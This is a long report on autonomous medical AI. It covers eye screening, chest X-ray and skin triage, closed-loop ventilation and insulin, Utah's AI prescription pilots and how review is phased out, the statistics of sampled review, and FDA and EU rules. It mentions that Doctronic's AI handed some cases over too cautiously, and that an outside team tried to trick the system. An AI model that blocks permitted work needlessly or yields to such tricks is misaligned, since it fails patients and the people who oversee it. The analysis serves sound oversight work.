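Screening prevents blindness only if the patients it flags get treatment. In the study by Gil and colleagues, 76 patients had a positive result and 34 of them (45%) went to the hospital's own retina clinic, where four needed injections or laser treatment. The study didn't record outside visits, so some of the other 42 may have gone elsewhere. In the ACCESS trial of screening for young people with diabetes, 16 of 25 patients with a positive result saw an eye specialist within six months, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*.

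Screening can also lose about half of referred patients when clinicians, rather than AI, read the images. In *Eye and Systemic Disease Management Changes After Teleophthalmology Screening in Primary Care*, eye clinicians read the photographs remotely, and 35 of the 80 patients they referred (44%) had a recorded visit.

Patients seem more likely to follow up on a referral when they get their result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomized trial in Rwanda in which software flagged 275 patients. Half got the result at once, and half waited for a human grader. Within a month, 51.5% of the first group had gone for their referral, compared with 39.6% of the second. The comparison is fair because every patient had a positive result from the same software.

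The pooled figures are harder to trust. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, combined six studies and found that the odds of attending were 1.89 times as high with AI. But they counted routine screening together with visits after a positive result. The largest study, from Johns Hopkins clinics, is about screening. Rahmati and colleagues use its figures for 2021, when 54.5% of patients at clinics with AI had their eyes tested, compared with 40.3% at the others, a gap of 14 points. The original report, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, found that testing rose only 7.6 points more at the AI clinics between 2019 and 2021, so much of the gap probably existed before those clinics started using AI.

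A gain of 7.6 points is still worthwhile, and testing among Black patients rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics while it fell slightly at the others. But the overall gain is far smaller than some advocates expect. Paul Testa, the chief medical information officer at NYU Langone Health, told Katie Adams that full automation could bring US screening rates close to 100%. Screening did reach 100% in the ACCESS trial, compared with 22% for the usual referral, but its patients had agreed to take part and had the photograph taken at their diabetes clinic. Almost half of the adults at Johns Hopkins still went without a test, although their own clinics had the same kind of software.

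### Normal chest X-rays and skin lesions

Autonomous chest X-ray systems typically report only the X-rays they classify as normal with high confidence. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which works this way. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran it on past X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It would have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%) by itself, but these were only 8% of all the X-rays, since most hospital patients who have a chest X-ray have something wrong with them.

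The software also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with a critical abnormality. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, but it cleared only 130 X-rays in all, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more, with a sensitivity of 72% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. Part of that difference may come from old or trivial changes that radiologists saw but didn't think worth mentioning. In a clinic where most patients are healthy, the system would save more work, and a smaller share of its "normal" reports would be wrong.

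Skin cancer is a harder test because a patient whose lesion the software clears may go home and not come back. In England, family doctors send patients with a suspicious mole to an urgent cancer service, and most turn out not to have cancer. DERM, software made by Skin Analytics, assesses a magnified photograph of the lesion and can discharge the patient or pass the case to a dermatologist. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve the number of these patients who need a dermatologist, but found too little evidence about people with black or brown skin.

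Temporary approval suits a system like this if hospitals actually look for the cancers it misses. Missed melanomas can't be identified from the software's own records, so the hospital has to match discharged patients against later cancer diagnoses or have dermatologists reread a sample of cases.

### Measure, compare, adjust and limit

Unlike a screening system, which makes one decision and stops, a closed-loop system makes a new decision every few minutes or even every breath, and each decision changes the patient's condition before the next measurement.

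Automated insulin delivery is the most familiar example. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. A controller compares the current and predicted levels with a target and raises or lowers the flow from an insulin pump, up to a maximum that limits the harm from a bad reading. Most systems still need the user to enter meals, because insulin acts too slowly for the controller to keep up with the rise in glucose after eating.

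*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested one such system in 168 people. Those who used it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%. The control group, whose sensor and pump were not automatically linked, stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, and one person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis.

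INTELLiVENT-ASV, made by Hamilton Medical, applies the same cycle to a ventilator. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) describes the clinician as the controller in ordinary ventilation. She reads the monitors, compares the readings with a target and changes the settings, and nothing responds to the patient while she is away. With INTELLiVENT-ASV, she chooses the targets, and the ventilator monitors the patient and adjusts its own settings to meet them.

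If the patient's oxygen saturation falls below the target, the ventilator raises either the oxygen or the pressure it keeps in the lungs between breaths, then checks the effect. A second loop measures exhaled carbon dioxide and adjusts the size and rate of the breaths. These adjustments stay within preset limits. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol for patients who have had heart surgery, allows oxygen between 30% and 100% and pressure between 5 and 12 centimeters of water.

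Staff still make some decisions. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients* describes how the brain injury setting turns off automatic pressure control. Clinicians can also override any setting at any time. By the definitions used so far, this is a closed loop with a human on the loop, not an autonomous system.

Both loops rely on indirect measures of how much oxygen and carbon dioxide are in the blood. Exhaled carbon dioxide can be well below the level in the blood when the lungs are diseased. Under the heart surgery protocol, staff therefore compare the two and shift the target if they differ by 5 millimeters of mercury or more. Without that correction, the ventilator could keep exhaled carbon dioxide on target while the level in the blood stayed too high.

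### ACTiVE, a large trial of closed-loop ventilation

For years, the evidence on automated closed-loop ventilators came from small studies. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports ACTiVE, a randomized trial at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Of the 1,201 patients analyzed, about half received automated ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV. For the other half, clinicians set the ventilator by following a protocol.

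The closed loop did not help patients recover faster. Patients in the closed-loop group spent a median of 16.7 of the first 28 days alive and off the ventilator, compared with 16.3 days in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. By day 28, 37.2% of the closed-loop group and 36.5% of the other group had died.

The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal for intensive care doctors, concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation. That is slightly too strong, since the confidence interval runs from a 14% lower risk of death to a 25% higher one. Fewer patients on automated ventilation had a spell of severely low oxygen (16.0% against 21.1%), and fewer needed rescue measures such as being turned face down, but neither difference was significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Automated ventilation also kept patients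 within safe ranges more of the time, though only 13% of patients contributed data on this.

Earlier trials had more favorable results for automation. A Cochrane review cited by von Platen and colleagues pooled 21 trials with 1,676 patients and found that automated weaning shortened the time on the ventilator. One likely reason for the difference is that ACTiVE's control group got unusually good care. Its clinicians followed a lung-protective protocol and checked at least three times a day whether each patient was ready to breathe with less help. If so, most of the benefit comes from following good rules consistently, and whether a nurse or a computer follows them matters less. Hospitals whose staff follow such rules less consistently might gain more from automation than the seven ACTiVE units did.

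The other argument for closed-loop ventilation is that it saves work. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a trial with 24 patients, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the closed loop and 17 without it. ACTiVE didn't measure workload. Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond equipoise*, regard this as a missed opportunity, although some of them ran the trial. They want future trials to treat the burden on staff as a main outcome, and they accept that automation might add to it, because staff have to learn the system, watch it and check what it does. Fewer adjustments also won't let a unit manage with fewer nurses if a nurse still has to be close by to take over when the system can't continue.

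### When the machine hands back

For a hand-back to work, the machine has to detect that it can't continue, raise an alarm and leave the patient on a safe setting. Someone then has to come and understand what is happening. A missing signal, such as when the finger clip falls off, is the easy case.

A false reading that looks normal is much worse, because it doesn't trigger a handoff to a clinician. Carbon monoxide in the blood makes a standard finger clip read too high, so a closed-loop system would turn the oxygen down in a patient who needs more. ACTiVE excluded patients whose readings were likely to be unreliable for reasons like this. That exclusion protects a patient only if the staff know about the carbon monoxide. The transplant rule for colon biopsies has the same weakness.

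The safe setting to fall back on depends on the treatment. INTELLiVENT-ASV reduces its support to test whether a patient can breathe alone. If the patient's breathing or circulation falters, it restores the previous level of support and logs the change. An insulin pump that loses its sensor can return to the background rate that the user's clinic programmed. In eye screening, the default is to refer the patient. None of these settings is safe indefinitely. As von Platen and colleagues describe, when a ventilator is on fixed settings, nothing responds if the patient gets worse.

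The time available differs even more. An eye clinic has weeks to see a patient whose photograph was blurred. A nurse who answers a ventilator alarm may have a minute or two, and the saturation reading may not show her how sick the patient is. Suppose a patient needed 40% oxygen at midnight and his lungs then slowly filled with fluid. The closed loop kept his saturation at 93% by raising the oxygen a little at a time, until at five o'clock the oxygen reached 100% and his saturation started to fall. A nurse who had been turning the dial herself would have known by two o'clock that he was in trouble. The nurse who answers the alarm has to work out that the sensor is fine, that the patient has been getting worse for five hours, and that the usual first remedy, more oxygen, is already at its maximum.

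An earlier alarm would help, for instance one that sounds when the oxygen has risen by 20 points, whatever the saturation. A display of the last few hours' settings next to the current ones would also help. Von Platen and colleagues quote a rule for automation in anesthesia that machines should be transparent, which applies to cases like this. Practice matters too, since nurses who seldom set a ventilator by hand may be slower at it when they have to.

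There is little evidence on how often ventilators return control to clinicians. In ACTiVE, the typical patient in the closed-loop group spent 96% of the time in that mode, which would leave about three hours outside it over three days of ventilation. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, an earlier study partly funded by the manufacturer, gives a similar figure of 95%. These percentages don't distinguish a lost signal from a doctor's decision to switch modes, or show how long anyone took to respond. To find out, a hospital would have to record every return of control, its cause and the time until somebody took over.

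Automated insulin systems usually return control to the patient or a parent, who may be asleep. The tube that carries the insulin can also kink or come loose. The controller then increases the dose as glucose rises, but none of the insulin arrives, and after a few hours the patient can develop ketoacidosis. The pump's records would still show a large dose. Users learn to check the tube when their glucose stays high for no obvious reason, a skill the automation can't replace.

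### How much of this applies to language models

It is hard to draw conclusions about a general language model from these systems' results because it can do many more things than any of them. The London test included almost 2,000 visits by patients with proliferative retinopathy, enough to measure how often each product missed it. That was possible because the software looks for one disease in one kind of photograph. A chatbot that takes any complaint would need a similar sample for strokes, another for meningitis, and so on for hundreds of conditions, with each sample covering the many ways patients describe the condition.

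Chatbots also lack a quality check on their input. IDx-DR detects blurred photographs before trying to interpret them. But when a participant in the UK chatbot trial wrote of a "terrible headache" without mentioning its sudden onset, nothing in the message showed that this detail was missing. A model can ask more questions, and better models do, but a clinic would still need to measure how often it stops asking too soon. The experience in Moga suggests that this deserves as much testing as the diagnosis.

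The developers of IDx-DR locked the software before the pivotal trial, so the trial's results apply to the product that the FDA authorized. Companies replace general-purpose AI models every few months, and each new model would need to be tested again.

A language model might still be able to work alone on a narrow task. Testa thinks blood pressure treatment is a good candidate for full automation, because the guidelines are well established and patients can measure their own pressure at home. Reaching the right dose can take six to nine months under current care. A language model could collect the readings and explain each change, while fixed rules limited which drugs and doses it could choose. Closed-loop insulin systems also adjust a dose in small steps from repeated measurements, and their record makes such a system more plausible. It would still need its own trial, and the same model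 would need another if a hospital then used it for a different task, such as deciding which patients with chest pain can stay at home.

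## How review is withdrawn in stages: the Utah prescription pilots

Utah has been testing AI on a similarly narrow task, with real patients, since January 2026. A generative AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people who already take a drug for a long-term condition. At first, a physician approves every renewal. Later, physicians review renewals after the AI has issued them, and eventually they check only a sample. Utah's protocol gradually hands the whole task to the AI, whereas the delegation criteria for colon biopsies assign each case to a pathologist or the AI.

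The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can allow this because it runs a "regulatory sandbox", which suspends some of Utah's own rules for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement covers 12 months, and the state decides whether to extend it.

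### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Suppose a man who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure has run out of refills. He creates a free account, and an outside service confirms his identity. He photographs his pill bottle, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his. It then looks him up in Surescripts, a record of prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If his doctor has changed the dose since he got that bottle, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

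The AI then asks how he takes the drug and why, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about his other medicines, allergies, recent changes in his health and any blood tests he was due. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. If his answers conflict or suggest a complication, it hands the case to a physician. He can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, he has to see a clinician.

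The agreement lists about 190 drugs for conditions from asthma to depression. It excludes controlled substances but originally included some drugs that can do serious harm, such as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

A record of filled prescriptions doesn't show a patient's latest blood pressure, their kidney tests or a hospital doctor's recent decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The office still decided against requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' full health records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline.

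The memo also argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than the AI's. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and in some practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each one. That comparison is fair, but the memo's other defense is weaker. It describes Doctronic's list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory tests, yet notes that kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

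### Three phases and their thresholds

Under the agreement, Phase One covers the first 250 patients, and a Utah-licensed physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. In Phase Three, physicians review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

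The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds. In Legion Health's separate pilot for renewing psychiatric drugs, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion's AI must also immediately hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

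The state has since tightened one of Doctronic's thresholds. Under the original rule, the whole list of about 190 drugs could move to Phase Two after 250 patients, little more than one patient per drug. Common blood pressure pills could have accounted for most of the 250, while some riskier drugs were never included. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move.

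### Acne prescriptions and the other pilots

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI diagnoses acne and starts treatment. The service costs from $4.99 a month, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI works from photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical information. It can prescribe only from a short list of topical drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

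ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily after the fact. After that, physicians review a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027.

The state's FAQ describes a stricter scheme for pilots of this kind. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. The company can't move to the next stage until, across hundreds of cases, physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the conditions that should stop it. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, which would narrowly meet the 95% threshold.

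Two other pilots, August AI's prescription refills and Expect Fitness's exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asks for help with about 40 more proposals.

### The medical board asks for a halt

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. In its letter, the board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient before every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system.

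The state refused the board's request the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Officials offered to share the pilot's data with the board. Doctronic's spokesperson said the company was "participating in the process as designed", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

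The state had a good answer for Phase One, since suspending a pilot in which physicians approve every renewal would have protected few patients and stopped data collection. But the board's objection is stronger for the later phases, when a physician sees the renewal too late to prevent it or not at all. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly objected that renewals often need individual judgment. The American College of Physicians (2026) then urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety.

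The state did not grant the board's request to suspend the pilot, but it set up a joint working group with the board and removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list.

### The first five months

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate. There was no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

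Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the main results from the first five months, which came out in May. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other six or seven. A second physician then looked at the disputed ones and usually thought the renewal was fine, leaving about two that neither physician would approve on the information available. The AI handed the remaining 28 requests to a physician, who considered about 19 of the handoffs appropriate and nine overly cautious.

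The first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The higher figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only disputed renewals, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% mark, though the companies may count agreement differently.

According to the state's slides, physicians also agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion. The agreement is less reassuring about dangerous cases, because both physicians, who worked for Doctronic, relied on what the AI had asked and recorded. If the AI never asked a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, neither physician would have known to worry.

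The American College of Physicians similarly argues that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants evaluators to count the significant problems the AI misses and the refills it wrongly approves or denies.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. That could add about nine approvals per 100 requests, all in cases where the AI had found some reason to stop. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Doctronic loosens the rules, the 91% figure will no longer describe the system that patients use.

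### What a clean record can prove

If physicians review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. If it were 3%, each prescription would have a 97% chance of being free of serious error, and the chance that all 100 were would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A clean record of 100 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%.

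The highest rate *p* compatible with *n* clean cases satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For large *n*, *p* is close to 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious error | Where the number comes from | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, approval in advance | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic, approval in advance | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla, review afterwards | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Doctronic, review afterwards | 0.3% |

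Fierce Healthcare, unlike the agreement, describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If that is correct, physicians would review only 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals, and finding no errors would rule out only error rates above 3%, instead of those above 0.3%.

Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. Giving six patients in 1,000 a cream that irritates their skin may be acceptable in return for quick and cheap treatment, but the same rate would be alarming if the error were giving a blood thinner to someone who is already bleeding.

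The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician recognizes every serious error, which the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt. If she notices only half of them, a clean record over 100 cases is compatible with a true serious-error rate of almost 6%, and a clean record over 500 cases with a rate of 1.2%.

A clean record also applies only to patients like those in the pilot. The first people to sign up for an AI prescription service may be younger or healthier than those who come later, and the state acknowledges in its memo that it doesn't know how the pilot's users differ from other patients. Doctronic hopes to add some injected drugs to its list once it has shown the system is safe, but physicians' experience with blood pressure pills would be of little use in judging those. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of this kind of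 "scope creep" in a commentary that TechTarget summarizes. But Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards.

### What a weekly sample can detect

Once physicians review only a sample of prescriptions, they can still notice when something goes badly wrong, but they will miss most rare errors. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, and a physician reviews 20 chosen at random and recognizes every error she sees. The table uses these invented numbers.

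| Prescriptions with a serious error | Errors per week | Chance that the week's sample includes one | Average wait until a sample includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 88% | About 1 week |
| 1% | 2 | 18% | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1 every 5 weeks | 2% | About 50 weeks |

If a faulty software update made one prescription in ten wrong, the physician would probably know within a week. If one in 1,000 were wrong, she would have about a one in three chance of reviewing prescriptions for a year without seeing an error. About ten patients would have received a wrong prescription in that time.

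Finding rare errors takes a large sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one prescription in 1,000, she would have to review about 3,000 prescriptions, or everything the AI issues in 15 weeks. For an error that affects one in 10,000, she would have to review about 30,000. As with the biopsies, choosing doubtful cases would find errors faster but miss those the AI makes with confidence, so she would still need to review some random cases.

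Protection against rare, serious harm therefore has to come from rules that don't depend on first measuring how often the harm occurs. Removing flecainide from the list is the simplest example. For blood thinners, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the AI ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days to have their kidney function checked.

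Testers can use simulated patients to check whether the AI follows such rules when someone reports a sign of bleeding. They could run 1,000 simulated patients who mention black stools in different words, some of them halfway through an answer about something else, and count how many the AI hands over to a clinician. In a similar test, an outside team tried to trick Doctronic's system and reported potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

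### Running the AI unseen

A hospital can also test an AI system before its output affects anyone's care. In silent deployment, the software receives real patients' data and records what it would have done, while clinicians decide as usual without seeing its output. Someone then compares the software's answers with the clinicians' decisions. Because a wrong answer can't hurt a patient, the hospital can collect thousands of cases before deciding whether to use the system in care. The Spanish trial of an AI assistant for family doctors was similar in the consultations where the assistant's suggestions were hidden.

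Silent deployment has one advantage over Utah's Phase One. In Phase One, the physician who reviews a renewal knows that the AI has recommended it, and may approve it for that reason. In a silent deployment, she decides without seeing the AI's recommendation, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that the AI was right.

Silent deployment has limits. A clinician's decision isn't always right, so an independent panel has to settle disagreements and ideally also check some cases in which the AI and the clinician agreed. If both renewed a drug that was damaging the patient's kidneys, the comparison would count that as a success. Silent deployment also can't show how patients respond to the AI, whether they follow its advice, or whether a physician takes over properly when the AI hands a case back.

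A program that reads biopsy slides can be tested silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, because the slide is the same whoever reads it. Doctronic's AI has to question the patient, so its test can't be completely silent. The nearest equivalent would be to let the AI conduct the interview, hide its recommendation, and have a physician decide from the same answers. Some patients would also need an ordinary interview with a clinician to reveal what the AI fails to ask. Doctronic could have done both during Phase One, when a physician had to review every renewal anyway.

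The company's proposal to the state cites a comparison with clinicians across 500 urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. But deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from noticing that a long-standing prescription is no longer safe.

### Rules for stopping and going back

A staged protocol needs stopping rules that the company and the regulator write down before seeing any results. Otherwise, a company with 91% agreement can later argue that 90% was good enough. Legion's pass marks meet this requirement for agreement, but they count a request for one more blood test the same as a dangerous refill. A better rule would add a separate limit for serious errors.

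The limit on serious errors can't be zero forever. If a system makes one serious error in 1,000 cases, there is a 63% chance that a review of 1,000 cases will include at least one. Physicians might make serious errors at least as often. One serious error should be enough to pause the AI while someone investigates. Whether it ends the pilot should depend on the cause and on how often physicians make the same mistake.

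The people who apply these rules should not work for the company. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the first results, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. An outside clinician with access to the original interviews, not just the company's summary of disagreements, would be much better placed to judge whether the program was ready.

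Someone also has to find out what happens to the patients, because a renewal can look correct on the day and still cause harm weeks later, for example if a diuretic slowly lowers a patient's potassium. Doctronic must report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", which leaves out patients who go to an emergency department and never tell the company. Someone could follow up by phone, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, calling patients near the end of a 90-day supply and asking permission to check their hospital and laboratory records. The calls should include people whose renewal the AI refused, because running out of a heart drug can also harm a patient.

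Finally, a pilot needs a way to return to full review. According to the state's FAQ, in pilots like Nolla's the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Doctronic's agreement leaves more to judgment, since the state can demand a plan to fix a problem or end the pilot at any time.

Restoring full review also takes staff. In the invented example, a physician reviews 20 of 200 prescriptions a week. If an error triggers full review, she has to read all 200 while patients wait. Unless the company has other physicians ready, it will have to turn patients away, or she will approve prescriptions too quickly to catch the next mistake.

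## Who is responsible when no clinician decides?

When a physician approves every AI prescription, as in the first phase of Utah's pilots, a licensed person is responsible for each one. Once physicians no longer approve each prescription, it is much less clear who is responsible, because most rules on medical software and medical mistakes were written on the assumption that a clinician makes the final decision.

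### When software counts as a medical device

US law exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that isn't legally binding, exempt software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from sensors or laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous series of glucose readings.
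- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses, single test results and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It allows her to review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and what information is missing for the patient in question. In one of the FDA's examples, a developer trained a program on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, but doesn't properly disclose which parts of the record the program uses or which ones most influenced a recommendation. A doctor can't check the basis for its advice, so the program is a device.

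The doctor also needs time to check. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

The FDA also won't enforce the rules for otherwise exempt software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the January update as a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

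The exemption's weak point is that it depends on what a clinician could review, not on what she does review. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users understand the software, but it doesn't ask for a trial showing that clinicians catch its errors. A program could therefore meet all four conditions even if its users accept most of its mistakes, and the trial in Pakistan showed that wrong advice can mislead even trained physicians.

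The exemption doesn't apply without a clinician, because the FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers a device. A program could recommend an antibiotic to a doctor without FDA review, but it would be a device if it sent the same recommendation straight to the patient. The FDA can still choose not to enforce its rules for low-risk products. A state can't make that choice for the FDA, since a sandbox like Utah's suspends only the state's own rules.

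### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most medical devices that use AI fall into this group because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess them before sale.

*Article 14*, the European Commission's amended text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The amount of oversight must suit the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy.

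Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each medical output. Only certain systems that identify people from biometric data need individual results confirmed, normally by two people, before anyone acts on them. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, read the Act more strictly than its text supports and conclude that clinical decision support can't function fully autonomously. A laboratory that issued automated reports on normal biopsies might comply if its staff monitored the software and could both reverse its reports and shut it down.

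It is unclear how much monitoring would be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when a person understands a system's limitations well enough. It is much harder for an inspector to confirm that a pathologist would know when to press a stop button than to confirm that the button works.

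Manufacturers of AI medical devices do not have to meet these duties yet. An amending law moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports.

The duties may change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. MedTech Europe, a trade association that wanted a single set of rules, now sees that revision as its best chance of getting one. The European Parliament plans to vote on the revision in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

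### One wrong prescription

Device rules are meant to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays after it happens. Suppose a woman in the US asks an AI service to renew her prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner, and mentions that she has started taking ibuprofen. The combination makes serious bleeding more likely, but the AI renews the prescription for 90 days. Ten days later she is in the hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

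To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that someone with a duty to them fell short of the accepted standard of care, and that this caused their injury. Courts rely on expert witnesses to explain what a competent clinician would have done.

If a physician approved the renewal, she is the obvious defendant. If the ibuprofen was on her screen, an expert could testify that a careful doctor would have phoned the patient first. The clinic that employs her would usually be liable for her negligence too, and the patient could sue it separately for giving her too little time to read each case. If the AI's summary left out the ibuprofen, she has a much better defense, and the patient has a stronger claim against the company that made the software.

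The patient could sue that company for negligence or for selling a defective product. The company would probably reply that the physician made the decision. In most states, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Courts haven't settled whether that defense covers software that interviews patients directly, or whether such software is legally a "product".

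**A clinician was monitoring.** Here the AI sent the renewal to the pharmacy, and a physician reviewed it later. If she read it the next day and saw nothing wrong, the patient has much the same claim as before, because a phone call in the next nine days might have prevented the bleed. If her review was scheduled for the end of the month, the bleed had already happened, so a mistake in that review can't have caused it. If she checks only a 5% sample and this renewal wasn't in it, she may have made no mistake.

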